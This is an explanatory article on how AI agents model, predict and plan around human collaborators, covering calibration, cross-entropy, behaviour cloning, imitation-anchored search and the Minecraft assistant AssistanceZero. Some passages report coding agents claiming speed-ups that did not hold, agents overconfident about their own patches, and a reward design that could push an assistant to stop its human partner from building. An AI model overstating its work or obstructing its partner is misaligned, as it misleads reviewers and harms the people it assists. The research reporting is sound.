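# How AI agents model their human partners, plan with those models, and respond when a confident prediction fails

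## What is a model of a human partner, and what does it mean for its prediction to fail?

A partner model is a learned model that gives probabilities for what a human collaborator will do next or approve. AI agents can use such models when they share a task with a person, such as when a robot passes parts to a worker, a self-driving car merges beside human drivers, or a program writes code that a person will review. Game theorists were already modelling the other player in the early 1950s. Because much of the early work concerned competitive games such as chess, many researchers still call the whole subject "opponent modelling", even when the other party is a colleague.

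*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model in general as a function that takes in some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent. That prediction can be about a goal, a plan or a broad style of play. A partner model's prediction is a probability distribution over the next action, P(a | H), the probability of action a after history H. One of the oldest versions, fictitious play, counts how often the other player has made each move and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Many current versions use a neural network instead of counts. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes one, from the self-driving car company Waymo, that learns from real traffic and outputs a set of paths another vehicle might take, each with a weight.

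Albrecht and Stone regard probabilistic models as more robust than models that predict a single action for each situation, because single-action models can't account for people who make mistakes or vary their behaviour on purpose. They would, however, be easier to learn and plan with.

Suppose a coding assistant has finished a change to a shared code base and must submit it to a human reviewer. The reviewer can only accept or reject the change, so a single number, the probability of acceptance, specifies the whole distribution over the reviewer's actions. A partner model of this kind is called an acceptance model. The assistant's model gives a 95% probability of acceptance, but the reviewer rejects the change.

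A 95% chance of acceptance is high for real projects. Programmers usually submit a code change as a pull request, which a project's maintainers either merge or close. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. To justify predicting 95% instead of 71%, a model needs information about this change or this reviewer, which it gets from the history H. That history can matter more than the work itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 cases in which agents tried to make software run faster. Acceptance ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the same repository had previously merged other agent pull requests, while most of the content features the researchers recorded did not distinguish accepted fixes from rejected ones.

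### Predicting a verdict and knowing what the reviewer wants

An acceptance model predicts a reviewer's behaviour, but inferring what the reviewer wants requires more than data.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better results. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses the term "planner" for whatever mixture of good sense and bias turns a person's reward function into that person's policy. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

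They show that an observer who knows the policy perfectly, and so has nothing left to learn from further observation, still cannot determine the reward. Suppose a reviewer rejects every change that comes without tests. The reviewer may want tested code and act accordingly. Or the reviewer may want nothing and reject such changes by reflex. Or the reviewer may want untested code and get every decision backwards. All three readings predict the same verdict on every future change.

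Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd readings, at least if one measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program in any reasonable language. The absurd readings are among the simplest, since each needs little more than a description of the policy, and the fully reversed reading is about as complex as the sensible one. In everyday life, people rule out these readings using assumptions about how people work, which do not come from watching behaviour.

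This matters when somebody treats a high predicted chance of acceptance as evidence that the work is good, but not for forecasting alone. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 of the speed fixes that maintainers had merged. Eighteen achieved the claimed speed-up, three fell short of it, and nine showed no significant gain or a regression. The maintainers presumably wanted faster software, but a model trained on their decisions would learn to predict merges, including the nine that brought no significant speed-up.

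### Planning around a partner

Most agents use their forecast of the partner to choose their own actions. The standard target is the best response, which is the policy that earns the most reward when the partner behaves exactly as the partner model predicts. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for an assistant that helps a person build houses in the video game Minecraft. The person and the assistant share one reward function, but only the person can see the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from the person's actions. Because the real person may not behave as the model predicts, the best response to the model may not be the best policy with that person.

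Assuming that the other player is perfect is fairly harmless in a competitive game, but it can hurt both players in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of each. In the competitive game, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but the human blunders and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent expects a perfect partner and picks the branch worth 8 points to both of them. The human makes the wrong move and they get 1, the worst outcome in the game. A partner's mistakes do the most harm when the agent's plan depends on there being none, so a cooperative agent needs a model of people that includes their errors.

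One common way to find good actions is tree search. The agent simulates a sequence of actions, estimates the value of the resulting position, and repeats this many times, spending more effort on promising branches. It then takes the first action of the best sequence it found. Each pass of Monte Carlo tree search, the most widely used variety, has four phases, which the survey *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) lists as selection (walking down the part of the tree already built), expansion (adding a new position), simulation (playing on from there, with random moves in the basic version) and backpropagation (sending the score back up to every position along the path). When a person shares the task, what happens next also depends on that person's moves, which the search can get from a partner model.

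### Scoring a prediction

The surprisal of an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, measured in bits when the logarithm is base two. Either result of a fair coin flip has a surprisal of 1 bit. The model had given the reviewer's rejection a probability of 5%, so the rejection carried 4.3 bits, whereas acceptance would have carried 0.07. Other measures of surprise exist and behave differently, but this one requires only the model's own forecast. Surprisal therefore depends on the observer as well as the event, as Dinparastdjadid and colleagues stress. For someone who had thought rejection and acceptance equally likely, the same rejection would have carried 1 bit.

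A model's cross-entropy is the average surprisal of many real human actions under that model, and a lower value means better prediction. In the Minecraft study, Laidlaw and colleagues computed it for several models of human builders. A model trained to copy recorded play scored 1.89, and a model based on the assumption that people build as efficiently as they can scored 6.85. If those figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the copying model typically assigned a probability of about 15% to the action the person took, out of more than 20,000 conceivable ones, and the efficiency model assigned about 0.1%.

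Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily because the negative logarithm grows steeply as probabilities approach zero. Suppose an acceptance model assigned a 95% chance of merging to every pull request that Ehsani and colleagues collected. It would be right 71% of the time, but its cross-entropy would be 1.29 bits, worse than the 1 bit of a model that always assigned 50%. A model that always assigned 71% would score 0.86 bits, yet it would have the same accuracy as the 95% model, since both predict a merge every time. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that accuracy depends only on which outcome a model rates likeliest, not on how much probability it assigns to that outcome, whereas cross-entropy reaches its best expected value only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

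The 95% model and the 71% model differ in calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Checking calibration means grouping a model's predictions by confidence and comparing each group with what happened. Of all the changes the model gave a 95% chance of going through, about 95% should have done so. If fewer did, the model is overconfident. The check needs many predictions because calibration is a property of the whole set, so a single surprising verdict does not make a model miscalibrated.

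Overconfidence in coding agents is well documented. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents inspect finished patches for 100 difficult programming tasks and estimate the chance that each patch was correct. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, since superseded, gave 73% on average, and 35% of the patches worked. (Success here meant solving the task, with no human reviewer involved, so these are cousins of an acceptance model and not examples of one.)

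Learning a correction from past results can repair this sort of error after the fact. For the GPT agents, it cut the average gap between confidence and outcome to about one percentage point, but it did little to show which patches to trust. Given one patch that worked and one that failed, the original estimates ranked the working one higher only 58% of the time, barely better than guessing, and a correction that merely rescales the estimates doesn't change their order. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result on two other sets of coding problems, where corrected probabilities carried little or no more information than the overall pass rate. The always-71% model is the extreme case, since it is calibrated on its own collection of pull requests but useless for choosing among them. A forecaster can also be badly calibrated and still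 come close to the best achievable average score, as *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) notes. An agent that plans with a partner model therefore needs predictions that are both calibrated and informative about which outcomes are more likely, and it has to check for each property separately.

### What one rejection proves

If the assistant's model of the reviewer is perfectly calibrated, the reviewer will, on average, reject five of every hundred changes that the model gives a 95% chance of acceptance. A model whose 95% predictions never failed would be underconfident. One rejection, with its 4.3 bits of surprisal, therefore doesn't prove that the model is faulty. It is some evidence of a fault, because a rejection is ten times as likely if the true chance of acceptance was 50% than if it was 95%. The strength of the case for a fault also depends on how plausible the 50%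 figure was before the rejection.

Several failures close together are stronger evidence against a model than a single failure. If ten predictions each have a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the binomial distribution gives a 59.87% chance of no failures, 31.51% of exactly one, 7.46% of exactly two, and about 1.2% of three or more. One failure in ten is therefore ordinary, and a sound model will have two now and then, but three give good grounds for suspecting the model.

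An agent that makes a thousand such predictions and checks them in batches of ten should expect roughly one batch with three or more failures even if its model is accurate. The check can also miss a seriously overconfident model. If the true acceptance rate were 85%, failures would be three times as common as predicted, but only 18% of batches would have three or more. The weakest assumption is that outcomes are independent. A release freeze or a hurried reviewer can cause several rejections at once, so the assistant may count one piece of bad luck as three failures.

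A rejection may have nothing to do with the quality of the agent's code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined why 353 pull requests from coding agents were rejected. In 35.7% of them the agent's work was visibly at fault, with failing tests or a reviewer saying that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons: they were duplicates, had been superseded by newer work, or had gone stale. The remaining 33.1% had no discernible reason. A model that predicts acceptance should predict all of these rejections, whatever their cause. But an assistant that took each one as a judgement on its code would be wrong about as often as it was right, and possibly more often.

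How good a partner model must be before an agent should plan with it seems to depend on how the agent uses the model. In a simplified cooking game, Carroll and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate human play predicted new players rather poorly. Even so, an agent trained alongside that model worked better with real people, on most kitchen layouts, than agents trained only with other AI agents. But in simulation, a planning algorithm given an inaccurate human model could do much worse than one given an accurate model, because the agents got stuck.

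The second question is when an error means that something new is going on. The reviewer may have adopted a stricter standard, the change may be of a kind the model wasn't trained on, or this may just be one of the five in a hundred rejections that the model predicted. Surprisal can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the probability the model gave, so the rejection carries 4.3 bits in all three.

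## How does an agent learn a model of its human partner?

An agent can predict what its human partner will do from an assumption about what people want, from recordings of what people did, or from both. It can also start with several candidate models and work out during the task which one best fits its partner. These methods need very different amounts of data and fail in different ways.

### Assuming that people choose well

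The approach that needs the least data starts from a reward function. If the agent knows what the person is trying to achieve, it can compute Q(a), the total reward the person can expect after taking action a, and predict that better actions are more likely. The Boltzmann model puts this into a formula:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing each result by the sum over all available actions turns the results into probabilities. The constant β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If one action is worth 1 point more than the only alternative, the model gives it a 50% chance when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 95% when β is 3.

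*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions two theoretical reasons for choosing this formula. It gives the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) that fits certain facts about observed behaviour, and it also follows if people must spend energy to find out which option is best. Other accounts of noisy choice are plausible too. Marketing researchers often use random-utility models, in which a person takes the option that looks best after random errors have shifted the value of each one.

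People have habits, but the Boltzmann model typically treats each suboptimal choice as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the person's preference for a short walk still predicts B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first, because under its formula the next action depends only on the current situation. Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, the simplified cooking game that Carroll and colleagues used, and it predicted their actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. The model had the game's true reward function, so a mistaken goal can't explain the failure.

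*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s), so the model can represent a person who is careful in some situations and careless in others. This should help when mistakes cluster in difficult situations. It would only partly help with the walker. Lowering β spreads the prediction more evenly over the three routes, but the model still ranks B first as long as β is positive.

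### Copying recorded behaviour

Behaviour cloning makes no assumption about goals. It takes recorded pairs of a situation s and the action a that a person took there, and adjusts a policy π, usually a neural network, to minimise the cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over all N recorded pairs. If most people in the recordings take the long way round, the clone will predict the long way round. The price is data. The Maia chess models, which clone players of different strengths, learned from roughly 10 million online games for each band of ratings.

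Clones can go badly wrong over long stretches of play. A clone learns from situations that people reached, but once it acts, its own mistakes affect which situations it faces next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a clone with an error rate of ε in familiar situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps. For example, a clone with an error rate of 1% would average 0.2 mistakes over 20 steps if mistakes didn't affect later steps. If its first mistake instead led somewhere so unfamiliar that it got every later step wrong, the average would rise to about 2, which is within the T²ε limit of 4.

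Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. It lets the clone act, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each situation the clone reached, adds the answers to the data and trains the clone again. The number of mistakes then grows only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from the clone's errors. However, the method requires an expert to be available during training.

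Later theory has made the problem look less severe. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations a clone needs can be independent of the length of the task. This requires cross-entropy training, a total reward that stays within a fixed range, and a class of policies whose complexity does not grow with the task's length. When reward can accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to the length if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, but it can grow with the square of the length if the expert's choices vary, as people's do. The main results also assume that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. In the paper's experiments with a walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make cloning worse, but the experts were trained programs rather than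 people.

A partner model's errors mostly don't compound when it predicts only the next action, because the real person's actions produce each new situation. Compounding becomes a problem when a planner runs the model forward for many steps, or when the agent's own unusual actions lead the pair into situations that the recordings don't contain.

Clones also tend to play worse than the people they copy, at least when those people are good. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Maia model trained on chess players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in very fast games. The weakest Maia models seem to beat the players they imitate if they always play the most likely move, because averaging over many players removes each one's peculiar blunders. Strong players may outplay their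 clones because they calculate ahead. A clone can learn their intuitions from recorded games but doesn't calculate, and in very fast games the humans have little time to calculate either.

### Learning from little data

Few collaborative tasks have 10 million recorded games, and a clone trained on scarce data can reach a reasonably low cross-entropy without learning how to do the task. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) trained clones on 20 games of Overcooked, each in a different kitchen, and tested them in new kitchens. The ordinary clone never delivered a soup. People in this game spend about 55% of their time steps waiting, and the clone kept its cross-entropy low mostly by assigning too much probability to waiting.

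Their remedy is based on the idea that people are usually closer to perfect play than to random play. An ordinary clone begins training with random network weights, which amounts to a prior belief that people act at random. Yang and colleagues first trained an agent to play well with copies of itself in a huge variety of kitchens, then used its weights as the starting point for the clone. The network then only had to learn from the scarce human data how people fall short of good play. These clones did deliver soups, and their scores were much closer to human scores.

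But the cross-entropy was almost identical with and without the better starting point, so this measure did not show which model could cook. The difference reappeared when Yang and colleagues trained assistants as best responses to the clones. Assistants trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes narrowly, while those trained with ordinary clones did worse than an agent that assumed a perfect partner. Every "person" in these experiments was a program fitted to human data or tuned to resemble it, so the gain has not been shown with real partners.

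### Searching close to the human policy

If clones of strong players fail because they don't look ahead, one can add the looking ahead. Imitation-anchored search, which Jacob and colleagues call piKL, takes a clone as its "anchor" and looks for actions with high value, but subtracts a penalty for straying from the anchor. The penalty is a constant λ (lambda) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the values stay fixed, the best compromise is to choose actions with probability

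P(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people play move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, but B is worth 1 point more. With λ at 10, the exponential multiplies B's weight by only 1.105, which raises its probability to 22%, so the model is nearly a pure clone. With λ at 0.25, the factor is 54.6 and B's probability rises to 93%. A move that people never play keeps a probability of zero however good it is. If the anchor gives all moves equal probability, the formula becomes the Boltzmann rule with β equal to 1/λ, so piKL can be read as a Boltzmann model that has learned what people tend to consider.

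The method needs both a clone and a way to estimate values. For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues got much the same effect from ordinary Monte Carlo tree search guided by the clone's probabilities. Adding search raised the share of human moves that the model ranked first from 51.1% to 51.3% for chess players rated around 1100, from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. When they let the search depart too far from the clone, accuracy on the 1900-rated players fell to 52.4%, below the clone's 53.2%. Search improved playing strength far more than prediction. The version with search won more than 85% of its games against the clone, and some settings won over 90% while still predicting human moves better than the clone did.

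They also tested piKL on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances and all move at once. In the version without talking, the clone proposed up to 30 likely actions for each player, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusted everyone's probabilities based on what the others might do. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much as it did. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% better than search with no anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better. Two agents that had learned mainly by playing themselves predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

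piKL therefore predicts human play about as well as a clone, or slightly better. Its main advantage is that the simulated person plays at a more realistic strength, which matters when a planner evaluates where a position will lead.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diplodocus, a later Diplomacy agent that drew λ from a probability distribution instead of using a single value. The distribution can be read as uncertainty about what type of player each opponent is, with high values standing for people who follow human custom closely and low values for people who mostly pursue points. The agent modelled the other players with the whole range but used a low λ for its own moves. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had the best average scores of everyone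 who played more than two games. That is good evidence that the model was useful for playing against people, but the scores don't measure how well it predicted any one of them.

### Updating beliefs about one partner

The models so far describe people in general, or people of a certain rating. An agent that works with one person for a while can do better by keeping a belief over several types of partner and revising it after each action with Bayes' rule:

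P(type | action) ∝ P(action | type) × P(type)

The types can stand for goals, skills, habits or anything else that affects behaviour.

In the example of the coding assistant and its reviewer, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 95% chance that the reviewer is lenient and a 5% chance that the reviewer is strict. A lenient reviewer would have a 2% chance of rejecting this change, and a strict one a 62% chance. The predicted chance of rejection is therefore 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.62, or 5%, as in the original example. The reviewer then rejects the change. Because the strict type accounts for 0.031 of that 0.05, the probability that the reviewer is strict rises from 5% to 62%, and the predicted chance of acceptance for a similar change falls from 95% to 61%. If the reviewer accepts that next change, the probability of strictness falls to 39%. The assistant learned a lot from one rejection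 without retraining, but only because its model already included a type of reviewer who would probably reject such a change.

Laidlaw and Dragan use the same idea to fix the Boltzmann model. They apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions. Before any observation, a policy's probability is proportional to exp(β × J), where J is the policy's average reward. A policy of always taking route A is somewhat unlikely at first because the route is longer, but it becomes more likely each morning the person takes route A. Since nobody can list all possible policies, they train one neural network that turns each random input vector into a different policy, and a second that predicts the next action from everything the player has done so far. On the Overcooked recordings, this model predicted people's actions nearly as well as a clone did. It needed no human training data,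 only the known reward and the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. It assumes that people are fairly close to optimal.

A person may also avoid an action because they are unable to do it. If a household robot's partner never carries the heavy box, the robot can't tell from one evening whether the partner is choosing not to or has a bad back. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, represent a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to chop or to handle plates, which the agent can carry over from one task to the next. Exact Bayesian updating would take too much computation, so the agent guesses 500 lists, plans how a team with each set of capabilities would do the task, and keeps the lists whose plan resembles what happened. It concludes that the partner can chop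 if more than half of the lists it kept include chopping.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks, but they were much less accurate for people. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 games of a version of Overcooked from 15 participants, whom the software prevented from doing certain things. The method often found no plan that resembled what the person had done, and it misjudged between 46% and 75% of the ten capabilities, depending on the group. Using up to 50 varied plans for each list of capabilities, instead of one, reduced the errors to between 27% and 39%, a large improvement but still not a good estimate. In one group, where participants lacked three of the ten capabilities, the improved method misjudged 29%, while an agent that assumed they could do everything would have misjudged 30%. Even a perfect list wouldn't tell the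 agent which plan its partner will follow, since in most kitchens the same two people can make the same dish in several sensible ways.

An agent can also infer only which strategy suits its partner, without modelling the partner in detail. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) grouped artificial Overcooked players by how well they worked with each other and trained a specialist teammate for each group. They also trained one network for each group, and one for all groups together, to predict a player's intentions, such as fetching an onion. When the agent meets an unfamiliar partner, it finds the group whose network's predictions best match the general network's and switches to that group's specialist. With full visibility, this method equalled or beat a single all-purpose teammate in six of seven kitchens. A rival method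 that used Bayesian updating picked the ideal action more often but had lower overall scores. The unfamiliar partners were all programs. If the list of intentions is too coarse, the method can confuse strategies that call for different responses.

Modeling a partner is harder when the partner is out of sight. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent separate running estimates of where a hidden partner is, what it will do in the next few moments, and what it tends to do in the longer run. In one kitchen, the agent scored 249 with unfamiliar artificial partners, against 165.5 for the best earlier method. Blanking out the estimates hurt performance most with the partners who spent the most time out of view. In a study with human partners, 66 participants scored higher with this agent than with two earlier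 ones and most often ranked it first.

### When the person learns or changes

People get better at a task while they do it, and they change their minds. A Boltzmann model with a fixed rationality parameter β predicts that a beginner will keep making the same kinds of errors at the same rate. A behavior-cloned model reproduces the skill of the people in its recordings, so it can't adjust its predictions as a partner improves unless its input includes that partner's recent history.

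Imitation-anchored search might cope a little better. Jacob and colleagues found that adding search to a Maia model improved its predictions even more for players rated above those it had learned from. Getting better at chess seems to change people's moves in roughly the way search changes the model's, so an agent could perhaps follow a learner by gradually lowering λ. But they compared different players, not the same players over time, and lowering λ would not help with a partner who gets tired or adopts a new goal.

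Bayesian updating has a different weakness: it is slow to adapt after a long record. Suppose the reviewer in the example has accepted a hundred similar changes and then becomes strict. If the assistant treats the reviewer's type as permanent, it would need 29 rejections in a row before it judged strict to be the more likely type. If the model instead allows a 1% chance that the reviewer switches type between one change and the next, two rejections in a row are enough. However, the assistant can then never become quite certain of anyone's type. Capability estimation also has trouble adapting after a long record, because the basic method pools the surviving lists from all past tasks. Tisnikar and colleagues report that the method adapted to changing partners in simulation, though their formal model assumes that capabilities stay fixed.

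An agent can also model how its partner learns. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) uses instance-based learning, a psychological theory that people value an option by averaging the outcomes they remember from similar choices, giving more weight to recent and closely similar ones. An agent can simulate this memory and update it after every round, so its predictions change as the person gains experience. In the paper's game, a medic and a firefighter each choose which of two burning rooms to enter, and the best choice often depends on where the other goes.

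In an experiment with 194 participants, teams whose agent predicted the person in this way earned 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.65 earned by teams whose agent ignored the person. With standard settings for memory and attention, the model matched at most 65% of people's choices between the two rooms, where guessing would match half. When Seow and colleagues later fitted the settings to each person, the match rose to 80%, but that figure is inflated because they measured it on the same choices they used for the fitting. In a simulation that replayed the participants' choices, agents with the fitted models earned more in rounds where the two rescuers should split up. However, the replayed choices could not respond to what the agent did, and a live agent would have to find the right settings while the person was still learning.

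## How is a partner model used inside tree search?

Suppose a cooking robot shares a kitchen with a person and must choose between two plans. Plan A earns 10 points if the person delivers the soup and nothing otherwise. Plan B earns 6 points whatever the person does. If the partner model gives delivery a probability of 0.8, plan A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, so the robot picks A. The break-even probability is 0.6, where both plans are worth 6. If the person actually delivers only half the time, plan A is worth 5, and by relying on the model the robot earns 1 point less on average than it would with plan B.

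A forecast error leads the robot to pick the worse plan only when the forecast and the true probability are on opposite sides of the break-even point. If the true probability were 0.65, the forecast of 0.8 would be wrong, but the robot would still pick the better plan. A more accurate model can therefore lead to a worse decision. Suppose the true probability is 0.55, so B is the better plan. A model that predicts 0.61 scores better on cross-entropy than one that predicts 0.3, but it leads the robot to pick A, while the less accurate model leads it to pick B.

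Most tasks involve a long chain of such choices, and the later ones can depend on what the person has done by then. Suppose the robot can also give up 1 point to watch for a moment and reliably learn whether the person is going to deliver. It would then choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, for an expected score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2 points, slightly more than if it chose A immediately. Tree search can find plans like this because it simulates the person's moves as well as the robot's.

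### Games with a hidden goal

The soup example assumes that the robot knows what the person wants. In an assistance game, such as the Minecraft building task, only the person knows the goal. The shared reward is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the human's and the assistant's actions, and θ (theta) is the hidden goal. If the designer fixes a model of the person, finding the best response becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for one agent that has incomplete information.

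Such problems quickly become hard because the assistant has to plan for everything it might later come to believe. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that computing optimal strategies during the interaction is intractable in general. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a version in which the pair play many rounds and both learn. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies could achieve. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. This limit is for the worst case, so a practical system may do much better in a game with helpful structure.

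Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10^400. Players build in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where each location holds one of ten block types, including air. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building one action closer to the goal and loses 1 point if somebody will have to undo it. The assistant needs little knowledge of the goal to dig out a foundation that the person has outlined, but a lot to add the final decorations.

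### How AssistanceZero searches

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero can work out the result of any move from the rules of the game. An assistant can't, because the next situation depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained a network that takes in the history so far and has four outputs, or "heads":

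- The policy head gives probabilities for the assistant's own next action.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The goal head gives, for every location in the grid, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The human action head gives probabilities for the person's next action. It is the partner model that the search uses.

Before each move, the assistant runs a number of simulations. Each one goes as follows:

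1. From the current history h, the search picks the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, π(a) is the policy head's probability for a, N is the number of simulations that have chosen an action at this point, n(a) is the number that chose a, and c is a constant. The second term is largest for actions that the policy head favours but the search has seldom tried.
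2. The search draws a human action at random, using the human action head's probabilities, and works out the new situation.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. If a location has a 70% chance of needing stone and a 30% chance of needing to stay empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it has not visited before. It then runs the network on that history, adds the value head's estimate to the rewards collected on the way, and updates the averages along the path.

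The value head replaces the random playouts used in basic Monte Carlo tree search. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in evaluation, the assistant favours the actions the search tried most often. An older consumer graphics card could run roughly 20 simulations in real time.

A simulated human action changes the building and becomes part of the history from which the goal head makes its next prediction. If the simulated person starts a sloping roof, the goal head can revise its probabilities for the rest of the roof, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn. The search scores the person's action with the goal probabilities that follow it, because the person's choice of block is evidence about the goal. The assistant can't see the goal, so its own choice adds no such evidence, and the search scores its action with the probabilities from before that action.

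### Training the network

During training, a fixed human model plays the person and can see the goal. The human action head has to predict that model's actions without seeing the goal. The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

- The policy term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the search's action probabilities and the policy head's, so the head learns to choose as the search did.
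- The value term is the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the reward that the pair went on to earn.
- The goal term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the goal head gave to the true house.
- The stability term penalises goal predictions that move away from those the network made when it originally played the game. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently.
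- The human action term is the behaviour-cloning loss, applied to the simulated person's actions.

Removing the network's memory of earlier steps reduced the share of the house that the assistant built from 25.2% to about zero. Removing the stability term reduced it to 18.1%, though both estimates have a margin of error of about 5 points.

They compared AssistanceZero with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from rewards, without search. A behaviour clone played the person, and the assistants had not seen the houses in training. Building alone, the clone took 200 placing and breaking actions and finished 70.8% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the clone took 158 actions and the pair finished 79.8%, with the assistant building 27% of the house. Two basic versions of PPO built 0% and 2.2% of the house, and the clone still took 203 and 200 actions.

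The researchers think PPO struggled because it had to learn from one noisy signal both to predict the goal and to act on the prediction. Most of its early placements were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Changing the reward and adding a second training signal raised PPO's share to 7.2% and reduced the clone's actions to 191. But the changed reward counted only the assistant's own blocks, which could encourage an assistant to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

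Turning off the search after training made no difference. Using the policy head alone, the assistant built 27.3% of the house and the clone again took 158 actions. The search seems to have been useful mainly during training, when the policy head learned to copy its choices. But this test used only 20 simulations per move and the same kind of simulated builder as in training. Search might still help with a partner who behaves differently.

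### Choosing the simulated person

The assistant learns to help whatever human model it trains with, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They trained two to build well by reinforcement learning, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero. They trained three more by behavior cloning on 18 games played by five people. In half the games the person played alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. The last three models used imitation-anchored search (piKL), with the cloned models as anchors.

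| Human model | Cross-entropy on people building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 30% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 40% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 66% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models trained by reinforcement learning built too fast and predicted people badly. The clones predicted best but built about half as much as real people, probably because their small errors accumulated. The piKL models predicted nearly as well as the clones and worked at close to human speed. When the researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others, the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst assistants overall and the piKL models produced the best, even though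 the clones had better cross-entropy.

The comparison depended on how closely piKL stayed to its anchor. With a looser setting, piKL finished 60% of the house after five minutes, compared with 42% for real people, and its cross-entropy rose to 2.28. With a tighter setting, its cross-entropy was 1.91, but it finished only 36%. The researchers chose a setting with which it finished 44%. They also had to give a small probability to actions that the search never tried, because a single such action by a real person would otherwise have made the model's cross-entropy infinite.

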